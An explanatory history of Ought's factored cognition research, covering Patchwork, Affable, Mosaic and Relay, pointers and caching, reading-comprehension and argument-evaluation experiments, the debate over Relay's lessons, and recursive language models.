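Patchwork lets H inspect earlier work. The pointer `$w1` leads to the final workspace of whoever answered the first sub-question, with its notes and its own sub-questions, and from there H can follow pointers further down the tree. Each workspace also points to its predecessor, so H can go back through earlier versions. If one version has two sub-questions and the version before it had one, the H who had the earlier version must have asked the second. If the notes differ, she must have rewritten them.

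H can also hand these pointers to a helper, who can open the workspace and check it for her.

Unlocking is the only action that doesn't appear in the chain of predecessors. The chain contains only workspaces, and unlocking changes which pointers are open in the context without changing the workspace. Ought therefore calls this a weak form of reflection.

In the sorting example, this can hide whether an H looked at the letters before answering. A careful H opens both letters, compares them and replies "yes", while a careless one replies "yes" without opening anything. Both leave a workspace with the same question, empty notes and no sub-questions. Similarly, the H at the top should open both `$a1` and `$a2` before replying, but if she opens only the first, the final workspace looks the same and an H who inspects it later can't tell. An inspector would want to check early on whether somebody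 looked at the evidence before answering, and in a tree where most data is behind pointers, that largely means knowing which pointers were open.

A helper can fill the gap by writing down what she read, but the inspection then depends on her honesty and patience. Ought thought that a full solution would probably have to make the whole history of contexts available to H through a pointer, and that contexts and actions might then have to be text with pointers, like everything else in the store. The scheduler already keeps contexts so that it can repeat H's actions, so Patchwork has at least some of this information but no pointer to it.

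H also seems unable to inspect a helper's work until the helper has finished. `$w1` stands for the workspace that produced the answer, so it presumably has no contents until the helper replies. If H unlocked `$w1` to find out why an answer was taking so long, she would have to wait for that answer first.

*Factored Cognition with Reflection*, an April 2019 post by the LessWrong user rmoehn (2019), announced a separate program called jursey, which answers questions in the style of HCH and supports reflection, "including time travel". The announcement is two sentences long and contains no results, so it shows only that one more person had found fuller reflection worth programming.

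### Questions that H can't take back

H can replace her notes, but she has no command to change or remove a sub-question. If she types 5091 instead of 5019 in the first of her three questions, the mistake stays on every later screen. Her second question will always contain `$a1`, the product of the wrong numbers. She has to ask all three questions again. Her screen then lists six questions, and whoever takes over the workspace next has to work out which three are worthless.

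With editable workspaces, H would correct the number and the system would mark everything that depended on it as stale. Ought proposed imitating edits by giving new helpers a pointer to the old computation. That would save almost nothing here, because all three answers depend on the wrong number. Even when more of the old tree is still correct, helpers have to spend some of their own time understanding a computation before they can reuse it, and Patchwork's record of it leaves out what people read.

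As far as Ought describes it, Patchwork doesn't tell H's unwanted helpers to stop, either. This wouldn't matter under a scheduler that works only on demand, because nobody would open the old answers. Under a scheduler that doesn't wait for demand, the helpers would keep multiplying by 5091 even though H no longer needed the result.

### From Patchwork to Affable

Ought warned that anyone who used Patchwork for long would probably run into bugs, and that the program's concepts were probably not powerful enough for a complete HCH system. Support for several users was only a sketch. For example, nobody had decided what should happen if a user asked a question that the program was already handling for somebody else.

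Ought reported in its July 2018 update that implementing Patchwork had taught it enough about the design problems that it planned to do more conceptual work before building anything else. Around the same time, it changed whom it wanted to hire for research engineering, from people with experience in machine learning or web development to people who were good at designing abstractions and might have built an interpreter or a compiler. This makes sense because people who implement programming languages are familiar with the problems Patchwork had run into, such as errors in values nobody has looked at yet, guesses that have to be undone and records of what a program did.

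In November Ought hired Derek Elkins, who had done research on functional and logic programming. Elkins wrote Affable, which, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), kept a command line much like Patchwork's but stored all its state in a standard SQL database that other programs can read. Ought expected the database to help with diagnosing problems, handling larger computations and reflection, a feature that was still planned at the end of December. Elkins also wrote internal notes on what pointers should mean.

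The update's plans for the following period include combining reflection, laziness and speculative execution in one prototype, along with distillation and a scheduler that uses the question-answering system to decide what to do next. Patchwork already had laziness and part of reflection, so Ought had to redo some of this work. Speculative execution was new, and it brought a remedy for answers that fail after H has passed them on.

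## Reusing a human's action when the data is still unread

Caching saves work only when the same context comes up more than once. In a tree that passes only plain text, this would rarely happen, because two Hs would have to receive exactly the same question. With pointers, each H sees so little that many contexts are identical.

Ought points out that if H chose her action while a pointer was locked, the system can reuse that action for every value that could be behind it. She couldn't see the value, so she would have done the same whatever it was.

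### Four actions for a list of any length

Suppose someone asks how long a list is, and Patchwork stores it in the same nested form as the letters a, b, c, d. An H who works sensibly can meet only four situations:

| What H sees | Her action |
|---|---|
| `what is the length of the list $1?` | `unlock $1` |
| the same question, with `$1` open and empty | `reply 0` |
| the same question, with `$1` open and showing `$2 $3` | `ask what is the length of the list $3?` |
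| the same, plus her sub-question with its answer `$a1` locked | `reply one more than $a1` |

A list with one element is enough to require all four actions. The first H unlocks the list, asks a helper about the rest, and replies. The helper unlocks the rest, finds it empty, and replies 0. Of these five actions, a person performs only four, because the helper's unlocking repeats the first H's.

A list of 1,000 elements takes three actions per element and two for the empty end, 3,002 in total. If the cache starts empty, a person performs four of them and Patchwork performs the other 2,998. Patchwork can then process the next list, whatever its length, without a person.

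This works because no H ever opens `$2`, the element itself. If the list held 1,000 different words and each H looked at her word before asking about the rest, each word would produce two contexts that nobody had seen before, one in which H asks and one in which she replies. A person would have to perform 2,003 actions, even though the words don't affect the length.

Ought's version of the example uses more sub-questions. H asks whether the list is empty, what remains after the first element, how long the remainder is and what one plus that length is, and then passes on the last answer. For 1,000 elements this takes 5,002 actions in the workspaces that deal with length, of which a person performs six. But those six actions only determine what Ought calls the high-level structure of the algorithm. An H still has to answer "What is 1 + #3?", and if she opens the number, she may face a new context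 every time.

A very common case is applying the same function to every item of a list. In a May 2018 talk on factored cognition, Ought noted that this always involves the same kinds of sub-questions: whether the list is empty, what its first element is, and what the function returns for that element. The function can also be behind a pointer, so the stored actions work for any function and any list.

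### What the reader still has to do

The four actions produce a chain of nested pointers instead of the number 1,000. The asker gets "one more than `$1`", where `$1` contains another "one more than", and so on down to 0. To read the answer, she has to unlock 1,001 pointers and keep count. The cache doesn't help her much, because each unlocking leaves one more layer open on her screen and so creates a new context. If the scheduler works only on demand, most of the 3,002 actions also don't happen until she starts reading.

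She could ask helpers to turn the nest into an ordinary number, but an H who sees 999 and replies 1,000 has acted in a context that contains 999, so counting to 1,000 this way would need a separate human action for each number.

The solution is to store the number itself behind pointers, as a list of digits that starts with the ones. To add one, H opens only the first digit. If it is between 0 and 8, she replies with that digit plus one and a locked pointer to the rest. If it is 9, she writes 0 and asks a helper to add one to the rest. About 20 human actions, nine of them for the digits 0 to 8, then cover both the list and the arithmetic. After one list of ten elements, the cache holds all of these actions. The reader of a four-digit answer opens about ten pointers instead of 1,001. Ought says that multiplying very large numbers would need the same treatment, with each number stored as nested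 pointers.

### If H doesn't always act alike

Reusing actions this way assumes that H is a pure function from contexts to actions, as Ought openly states. The same screen always leads to the same action, no matter who sees it or when. In its talk, Ought called the idea that all the people involved are essentially identical "obviously false" but adopted it to keep the problem simple.

People make slips. Suppose H means to type `reply one more than $a1` but types `reply $a1`. Without a cache, the computed length of one list is too low by one. With a cache, the system reuses that action for every non-empty list, so each H passes on the answer from below. The answer at the bottom is 0, so the system returns 0 for every list from then on. Nobody can correct this, because the system no longer shows that context to anyone. Christiano's own code gives a user who doesn't like what the system has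 memorised only one remedy, a command that deletes everything.

H may also know more than her screen shows. In Patchwork, a single user plays every H, and she may remember that the list has three elements because she typed it in. If she enters `reply 3` while the list is still locked, Patchwork stores 3 as the length of every list. So a locked pointer makes reuse safe only if H doesn't know what is behind it.

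The same assumption undermines the common practice of catching mistakes by asking several people and going with the majority. If each person is independently wrong one time in ten, a majority of five is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But if the asker sends five helpers the same question, she gets the first helper's answer five times from the cache, and the error rate is back to 10%. She could avoid this by numbering the attempts so that the contexts differ, but then all five helpers have to work out an answer.

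### Budgets that make every context new

Patchwork's notes on future work discuss adding budgets, but Ought noticed that budgets conflict with caching. The budget is part of the workspace, so two contexts that differ only in their budgets count as different.

In the list example, each H has a smaller budget than the H who asked her. This makes all 3,002 contexts different, so a person has to perform 3,002 actions instead of four, even though the budget has no bearing on what H should do, at least until it gets small.

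Ought suggests three remedies. The simplest, which Christiano used in some of his implementations, is to show H the budget rounded to the nearest power of ten. A budget that starts at 10⁹ can then appear as only ten numbers, from 1 to 10⁹. With four situations for each, a person faces at most 4 × 10 = 40 cases, apart from those where H has no budget left and must reply at once. Usually there would be far fewer. If each H passes on almost all of her budget, going through 1,000 elements barely reduces a budget of 10⁹, and H sees the same number each time.

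Rounding causes problems when the budget is small, though. An H whose screen shows 10 operations may have anywhere from 6 to 54. If she wants to give each of three helpers 10 operations, she can't tell whether she has enough.

Ought's next suggestion is to hide the budget behind a pointer, so that an H who cares about it can ask, for example, for the nearest power of ten. Hs who count a list without opening the pointer would again need only four actions. A helper who opens the exact figure to answer the question about the budget is in a new context again, so she would have to work through its digits one at a time, as in the arithmetic above. The last suggestion, a much bigger change with its own risks, is to replace exact matching with a prediction of when two contexts are similar enough for the same action to apply, even if the budgets differ.

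### Loops that run by themselves

Without budgets, caching also allows a failure that people on their own would be unlikely to cause. Suppose H doesn't know how to find the length of a list and passes the question on unchanged, hoping her helper will do better. A person who gets the question might try something else. But the helper's context is identical to H's, so a system with a cache repeats her action and asks another helper, who gets the same context, and this continues forever without any human seeing it.

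Ought avoided such loops with an explicit check but didn't describe how it works. The check can't just look for repeated screens, because in a correct run on 1,000 elements every helper also sees `what is the length of the list $1?`, as her asker did, even though her list is one element shorter. A useful check therefore has to compare the data behind the pointers, which no H is looking at.

Even then it would miss some endless runs. If someone asks for the length of the list of all prime numbers, each helper gets a different list, and the run never ends. No check can catch every endless run without also catching some that would finish. A tree with pointers can carry out any computation, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will finish.

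Budgets that shrink at each level down are a simpler way to ensure that loops stop, and Ought says they would make the check unnecessary. Rounding doesn't interfere with this, because it changes only the displayed figure and the real budget keeps falling. But a loop that starts with 10⁹ operations can still waste nearly all of them before it stops, and a long calculation that would otherwise have finished may run out.

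### Affable and the lambda calculus

Affable handles H's stored actions as a program that she writes as she goes along, and when it reaches a case with no code, it asks a person what to do. Ought reported that Affable can export the stored actions as reasonably readable Haskell. For the length of a list, the four actions would come to something like this:

```
length []             = 0
length (first : rest) = 1 + length rest
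```

Derek Elkins used this to test whether a finite number of human actions can automate any computation. He chose the lambda calculus, which can express every computation even though an expression can be only a variable, a function or the application of one expression to another. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its input. Elkins worked through a standard method of evaluating the lambda calculus, the CEK machine, which tracks the current expression, the values of the variables and what remains to be done.

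His first example was (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies one such function to another. The method goes through it like this:

| Current expression | What remains to be done | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| (λx.x)(λy.y) | nothing | take the function and set its argument aside |
| λx.x | evaluate the argument, λy.y | set the function aside and take the argument |
| λy.y | apply λx.x to it | go into the function's body, with x standing for λy.y |
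| x | nothing | look up x |
| λy.y | nothing | reply |

Each row is a different kind of situation, and together they cover nearly everything that can arise with the method. The other example, (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), gives two arguments to a function that returns the first. When H looks up x, the most recent entry in the list of variables is y, so she has to skip it and continue. Elkins probably needed this second example because with a single variable there is nothing to skip.

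He asked Affable what these two expressions evaluate to and supplied the actions by hand. Affable then evaluated all further expressions without human help, including exponentiation with Church numerals, which represent a number n as a function that applies another function n times. Some of the expressions never finish evaluating, so the correct behaviour is to run forever. A loop check like Patchwork's could interfere here, because some of these expressions keep returning to the same state.

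H can't have had to read the variables as ordinary names, because every new name would then have been a new context. The usual solution is to replace each name with the number of functions between the variable and the function that introduced it. H can then count down one step at a time behind pointers, much as in the list example. Elkins presumably used something similar.

He checked the result by reading the stored actions as code. For a claim about all expressions, this is better evidence than a few more examples, because the program is short enough to check case by case. It is still one person's check of his own work, and Ought reported it in a single paragraph without saying how many actions he had supplied.

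The test shows that a small amount of human input can specify a completely general procedure, which earlier arguments about universality had established only in theory. But Elkins knew the procedure before he started, and Affable ran it. Seven months earlier, Ought had distinguished between running a program and coming up with one. It said that if the approach fails on some problem, the reason will be that people who each do a short task can't come up with the right program between them, not that the approach can't run it.

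### Questions nobody has asked before

The lambda calculus suits caching because it has only three kinds of expression, while questions in ordinary language have no such limit. "What is the length of the list #1?" and "How long is the list #1?" mean the same thing, but the cache holds an action for only one of them, so a person has to perform four more actions to cover the other. "Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1?" has little in common with either, although here too one set of actions can be reused for every book.

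To go beyond exact matching, Ought suggests one kind of automation that would learn when two questions probably mean the same thing, and another that would decide when to hide a value behind a pointer. A program that imitates H in contexts she has never seen would go further. But Ought expects small error rates to build up. If an imitator chooses the wrong action once in 1,000 times, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,002 actions without a mistake. So the program must also detect which contexts to leave to a person. Ought was studying this problem in a separate project on predicting people's slow judgements, and had found it challenging to make any non-trivial predictions.

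Automating most of the actions is not enough. In a tree where each H asks two helpers, every new layer doubles the work. If software handled 90% of the actions, the same people could manage a tree ten times as large, but it would be only a little more than three layers deeper. Ought concluded that it has to automate entire subtrees, from the question down to the last helper. The cache does this when the task is to find the length of a list, because it can supply every action below the top of the tree.

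In the list example, the list is behind a pointer but the wording of the question is visible, so a new wording stops the automation. Ought therefore thought that full automation would need meta-execution, which puts the wording behind pointers too.

How often the Hs could reuse earlier actions depends on how much text each H can see. With 26 letters and a space, there are 19,683 possible screens of three characters, and a group of people could work through them all. For 20 characters there are more than 10²⁸. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to collect. With a smaller view, the cache fills up sooner, but the tree needs more steps to understand one sentence, if it can do so at all.

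Christiano's suggestion of an H who handles roughly the billion most common small questions falls between these extremes. At ten seconds per question, 1,000 people working eight hours a day could answer all of them once in a little under a year. It is unclear whether a billion would be enough. Ought left open whether a table of stored actions could ever hold everything H needs to know, or whether there are so many questions in so many fields that only a sophisticated machine-learning system could learn to answer as she would.

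## Experiments with people using Mosaic and Relay

Ought needed an app that many people could use at once to test whether people who each see only part of a problem can work out a procedure together. One candidate was Mosaic, Ought's 2018 web app for question trees with pointers. Mosaic has no automation, so a person has to take every action.

In July 2018 Ought wrote that perhaps it should have worked out the concepts in a command-line program like Patchwork before building a graphical app. It expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic once it was happy with the foundations. At that point it had only tried Mosaic informally, with one person playing every H. It planned to wait for a web app with cached actions before running extensive experiments, but it also thought it should already have run a basic one with several people. Even a small experiment would give evidence, with little effort,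 on how much harder a question becomes when the Hs really are isolated.

### Scheduling, limits and oracles

Ought first planned for a human manager to hand out workspaces to about five participants, but this was harder for the manager than Ought had expected. Over the second half of 2018, the web developer Zak Miller therefore added a scheduler, along with three other features that shaped the experiments.

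The scheduler keeps two people from working on the same workspace, spreads work evenly over the top-level questions, and has people finish sub-questions before anyone returns to the parent. The last rule amounts to eager evaluation, because helpers answer every sub-question H asks, even those whose answers she would never have opened. Mosaic's users had pointers, workspaces and budgets, but no lazy evaluation or caching to reduce their work.

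Mosaic budgets time instead of steps, but H still shares her budget with the sub-questions she asks. Miller also added bandwidth limits, which cap the number of characters that can enter and leave a workspace.

The last addition was the oracle, a participant with an unlimited budget and full background information. When people could obviously answer a sub-question by dividing it further, experimenters learn little from watching them do it, so the oracle answers it directly. The other participants can then work on the parts where division might fail. This only works if somebody can tell in advance which parts those are, because the oracle's correct answer would hide a failure in a subtree that only seemed easy.

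### Seven sessions on reading comprehension

In late 2018, Ought ran seven hour-long online sessions with Mosaic, about one a week for two months. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. All but the last session had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

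In the second session, for example, participants worked on five SAT questions, which produced five trees. Each person saw one workspace at a time, and the group discussed strategies and problems in a chat. If eight people had spent the full hour on 90-second turns, they would have had 320 turns, or 64 per question.

A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, and the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. The slowdown is roughly twelvefold if Ought was adding up everyone's working time. If it meant elapsed time, the increase in total working time was even larger, since more than one person could work on a tree at once. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and it introduced oracles partly to deal with this overhead.

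The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problem unnecessarily hard. Ought became more optimistic about limiting what people could read and write, for instance to 400 characters per workspace. That is about 70 English words, which take perhaps 20 seconds to read, and H can then think about them for as long as she likes.

A character limit is also closer to the idea behind these designs, which is to limit what H sees. An SAT passage had 500 to 750 words at the time, or very roughly 3,000 to 4,500 characters. At 400 characters per workspace, reading it once would take eight to twelve workspaces. In 90 seconds, a fast reader could read much of the passage herself and answer from memory.

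In its early internal experiments, Ought asked people to hold back, for example by not using all their time and not opening too many pointers. It later dropped this rule to make participation simpler and let people do anything Mosaic allowed, a setting it called "no holds barred". The old rule relied on people to keep their own contexts small, which they have little reason to do when they are trying to get the right answer. A character limit enforces this in software, provided that text behind an opened pointer counts towards it.

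Participants also disagreed about norms, such as whether H should spend or return a subtree's leftover budget when she can't use it well. They collected proposals in a shared document, but not everyone endorsed and followed them yet. Ought concluded that it wanted a mostly fixed group of participants who could build up skill at dividing questions.

### Relay, where everyone gets all the notes

Mosaic requires its users to work in a tree of subquestions. Ought used its other app, Relay, to see what people would do without a tree. Ben Goldhaber built Relay from an idea by Buck Shlegeris. The first player works on a problem for ten minutes and leaves notes and code. The next player continues in the same document and code, and this repeats until somebody finds the answer. Relay corresponds to the sequence of calls to H in Ought's taxonomy, with people as H. It had no pointers, so each player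 received everything earlier players had left.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. By the end of 2018, Ought counted 98 users who had made 281 attempts on 40 problems in about 47 hours. They solved four of the problems. Goldhaber and Evans later gave slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*.

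| | Mosaic sessions | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| What the next person gets | one workspace of a question tree | all the notes and code so far |
| Usual limit | 90 seconds per workspace | 10 minutes per player |
| Task | mostly SAT reading questions | Project Euler problems |
| Time for one person alone | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 to 90 minutes |
| Participants | 7 to 10 per session | 98 users, mostly strangers |
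| Total time | about 50 hours, including discussion | about 47 hours |
| Result | a few of the questions solved | 4 of 40 problems solved |

Four successes out of 40 is a better result than it looks, because most chains probably stopped too early to show whether they would have succeeded. Each problem received seven attempts on average, or 70 minutes of work, and one player working alone might have needed that long. With a twelvefold overhead like Mosaic's, even a problem that one player could solve in 20 minutes would have needed four hours, or 24 players.

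The longest chain had 41 players and worked on a problem about pandigital numbers, which use every digit. Their program kept a row of true-or-false flags to record which digits had appeared, and one line mistakenly set the flag for a number's first digit to false. That line stayed in the program to the end of the chain because the program had become so large that nobody could find the mistake in ten minutes. On another problem, the final answer was off by 0.00000001 after 13 attempts. On a third, Prize Strings, three players quickly built on each other's work and got it right.

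One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, which was in effect a sub-question. On a problem about primes, for instance, the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and he could write one without understanding the rest. Finding a bug, however, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

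Players found ways to cut down on reading. They labelled contributions with square brackets and strikethrough to show later players which parts of the document to skip. Some spent their turn reorganising the notes, restating the problem more simply, or writing tests for parts of the solution. Others kept a list of tasks and marked the ones that were ready to start. Like a locked pointer, a label can spare a player from reading a passage, but only if the label is right, and the player still has to scroll past the text.

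### What the sessions could not show

Ought called the Mosaic and Relay sessions exploratory. It ran them to improve its apps, strategies and choice of questions, and did not expect them to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Pressed for a view, it said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It felt confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably, but thought the experiments had probably not reached the hard core of the problem.

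The experiments also provide very little evidence about pointers, because Ought never compared trees with pointers to trees without them. Comparing Mosaic with Relay can't replace that test, since the tasks, time limits and people were all different. Some Relay players couldn't have solved their problem alone, so a chain may have failed for reasons unrelated to how they divided the work.

A fair comparison would also be awkward to design. Under a 400-character limit, a tree without pointers can't take in an SAT passage, so the experimenters would have to cut it up beforehand and decide who gets each piece. Under a 90-second limit, a person may not need pointers for a passage that short. A useful test would use texts that are too long for one person's turn but that people could still copy out in parts.

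### From writing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought switched from what it calls factored generation, in which participants divide up the task itself, to factored evaluation, in which they divide up the job of judging answers that somebody else has written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of finding all the nouns in a sentence. Participants in a generation experiment would list the nouns, while those in an evaluation experiment would say whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer.

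Ought made the change partly because any interesting task required an extremely large tree, and oracles could shrink it only if somebody chose the right subtrees to keep. Ought considered giving that choice to adversaries who win if they find a case where dividing the task fails, and realised that this was already close to factored evaluation. It also saw no point in having a tree reproduce answers that experts or trained models can already give. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. A machine-learning system that can't copy demonstrations exactly also needs judgements of its attempts, because demonstrations alone don't give it a way to tell better attempts from worse ones.

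In the new experiments, a judge faces a question about a text she hasn't read, such as what a music critic thinks of an album. She can read at most 650 characters. Two experts who have read the whole text each give her an answer. One is honest, and the other is trying to trick her. She can ask up to six further questions before she decides. The experts give competing answers to each of these, and a new judge chooses between them in the same way.

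Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk from June 2019, includes a demonstration about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. A judge has to choose between two answers about whether it could have worked. She asks for the best argument that the first answer is better, and then asks how strong that argument is. A second judge considers that last question without seeing the rest. The process continues until a judge can choose between two answers without asking anything.

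Ought's descriptions of these experiments, including its talk, don't mention pointers. The second judge in the Habakkuk example must receive the argument she is assessing, but the software may have used a pointer or copied the text. The bigger change is that the experts choose which quotes a judge sees, whereas an H with a pointer to a review decides which part to open next. The rule that nobody can lie about a quote or its position gives both experts something fixed to argue from, as unalterable pointers do in debate.

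By October 2019 more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week on these experiments, three times the total for all seven Mosaic sessions. But Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on reading comprehension. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge if people played the game often enough, but many strategies fitted only the particular rules and the album reviews. One of the more general ideas, from Christiano and William Saunders, was for the judge always to ask the experts what procedure she should use to decide between the two answers, and then follow it. This is a form of indirection, but it doesn't use pointers to hide the question as meta-execution does. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient on its own.

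Trees grew too large here as well. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments to 22 participants, without reaching a decision at the top. If every judge used all six questions, a tree with three layers below the top would need 259 judges. In Ought's remedy, Most Interesting Branch, the experts agree to argue over a single path and accept each other's answers everywhere else, so the same tree needs only four judges. Lazy evaluation would also leave most of a tree unbuilt, but it would build the parts H decides she needs rather than the path the experts decide to dispute. Most Interesting Branch should work when a wrong answer depends on one clear falsehood, but it would probably miss one that rests on several small distortions in different branches.

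Ought had meanwhile begun replacing Mosaic, which it had designed for factored generation and which suited the new experiments poorly. It had predicted in 2018 that it would rewrite Mosaic, but it did so because it had changed the kind of experiment it ran, not because it had settled what pointers should mean.

### Arguments about film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports the most carefully measured of these experiments. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it that is almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then builds a small argument for the claim, even if it is false, out of subclaims and quotes. A second expert adds quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge sees only one step and decides either whether the quotes support a subclaim or whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim.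 The system accepts the claim only if every step looks valid.

To measure what the structure adds, Ought tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they saw quotes for and against it. At depth 2 they saw the full tree, with about four steps per claim. Ought collected 2,722 judgements in total.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
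|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who see part of an argument can therefore do better than judges who see only the claim. But judges got 34 claims right at depth 2 and 33 at depth 1, which gives no reason to think the extra layer helped. Ought said its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

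These results are also a best case, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements separately for each depth after seeing the data. With a different rule, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended a lot on whose judgement counted. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and Ought didn't believe the results would apply to a broad set of claims.

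The mistakes show what a judge loses when she can't look at the text. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other parts of the review make this clear, for instance by mentioning that one is a college graduate. But a rebuttal could contain only about 200 characters of quotation, and no passage that short settled the matter. A judge with a locked pointer to the whole review could have asked a helper how old the activists are.

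Pointers would not have fixed everything, though. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one of its rules, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing key evidence. One claim's author wrote that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad to see the film's political statement reach the world. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited by its artistic treatment of history. A judge who doesn't notice that evidence is missing won't think to open a pointer that could supply it.

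### Why Ought turned to a product

Ought later moved from these experiments to building Elicit, an AI research assistant for people who review scientific literature. In an August 2022 Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought explained that choosing the right task for the early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use.

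Users' needs determine Elicit's tasks. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, the system can check whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought regarded this as an implementation of factored cognition, with language models in place of people. Elicit still divides long texts among reasoners that each see a small part, but the user is no longer one of them.

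### The dispute over Relay

In a 2022 post that he described as deliberately one-sided, the alignment researcher John Wentworth used Relay as evidence against the whole approach. He argued that HCH is in effect an infinite bureaucracy, and that people who have worked in ordinary companies already know that humans are bad at dividing problems. A participant told him that the shared document was mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the problem alone. Wentworth said this basically matched the official account.

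It matches only in part. The player who described the ten-page document supports the complaint about notes, but Goldhaber and Evans also describe players who built on each other's work, and they don't mention a lone solver. They wrote that Relay was "probably" less efficient than working alone, hedging because they had made no rigorous comparison and the players were inexperienced. Goldhaber commented that he could conclude little about the larger question, since the problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result. Wentworth also said that he first heard of a planned Ought experiment in summer 2019 and predicted that it would fail. Unless he misremembered the date, that experiment can't have been Relay, which had ended the previous November.

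Relay is also a poor test of the designs that Wentworth was criticising, because its players received all the notes and no separate sub-questions, and so worked without the devices that HCH relies on. His broader point doesn't depend on Relay, however. He thought everyday experience offers far more evidence than any experiment Ought could afford, and that a general method for aligning AI needs most hard problems to be divisible.

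Rohin Shah replied that he had predicted Relay's difficulties before anyone played. For one hard puzzle he had guessed a slowdown of more than 50 times, which meant more than 1,500 players. He had thought it plausible that on an easier problem the fifth player would ignore the others and solve it. He was still hopeful about trees of AI systems because every helper is a copy of one model, so developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, while a human organisation has to train each new person. Wentworth accepted this argument but said it should then be central to the proposals and a priority to test on people. He didn't accept Shah's other argument, that a tree could be vastly larger than any company, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

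Wei Dai, though also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was relying too much on human institutions. He argued that much of their inefficiency comes from people having different interests, a problem that copies of one H would not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Another commenter supported Wentworth from experience on engineering teams of ten, where everyone needed a heavily overlapping understanding of the project because, for example, a problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm. The commenter said that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

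Ought's chief operating officer, Jungwon Byun, writing as jungofthewon, thought the two sides could trade real-world examples in an "endless and uninteresting game". She preferred to ask how alignment researchers could get better at learning from results, for instance by adapting the practice of registering predictions before an experiment. Ought's 2020 report had already listed the lack of such a plan as one of its flaws.

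Pointers came up only briefly in the exchange. Wentworth was more optimistic about simulating something like a society, with small teams that talk freely and independent contractors who bid for work. One commenter replied that strong HCH could support this if every H could be relied on to pass the necessary pointers, but conceded that they can't be.

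## Language models that open long inputs piece by piece

Ought's sessions did not compare trees with pointers to trees without them. That comparison is much easier when models take the role of H, because an experimenter can give the same question to fresh copies of one model under each condition, and no copy remembers another's attempt. Several teams have run such experiments since late 2025. A model that uses pointers usually also has code, search tools and a bigger budget, so it takes some care to tell whether the pointers or something else produced any gain.

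### An H that looks up one fact at a time

The oldest relevant experiment is in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which tried amplification and distillation on five toy problems. One problem is to work out where a given element ends up after many applications of a rule that rearranges 64 elements.

H was a short hand-written program that never saw the whole rule. It could ask sub-questions of the model being trained, and it could also ask "primitive questions", such as where the rule sends one particular element, which the system answered immediately and correctly. To find where x goes after five applications, H asks the model where x goes after two and gets y. It asks where y goes after two and gets z. It then asks a primitive question to find where the rule sends z, which is the answer, so H has looked up one of the rule's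 64 entries.

A primitive question does roughly what unlocking does in Patchwork, since H can use an element's name as a short reference to an entry it hasn't seen. But H couldn't pass an unread entry to a helper, and didn't need to, because the model in training read all the facts of each problem and only H had a limited view.

Learning from answers that H produced by dividing questions into parts took modestly more training steps than learning from correct answers, and about twice the computation per question. But the system consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas learning from correct answers required tens of millions of them. H could also reply "?" when its helpers' answers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Patchwork had no separate mark for failure.

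Christiano and colleagues said that these experiments provide no evidence on whether people can divide interesting real tasks, because a program did the dividing. The experiments also don't measure the value of the narrow view, because H's program would have asked the same questions if it had seen the whole rule.

### A long input under a short name

The most text a language model can take in at once is called its context window. For GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, the window is 272,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Answers often get worse well before the input reaches this limit.

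*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the input out of the model's context window. According to Prime Intellect, a company that has made the method a major focus of its research, Zhang first described it in an October 2025 blog post. The paper followed in December, and the figures here come from its 2026 revision.

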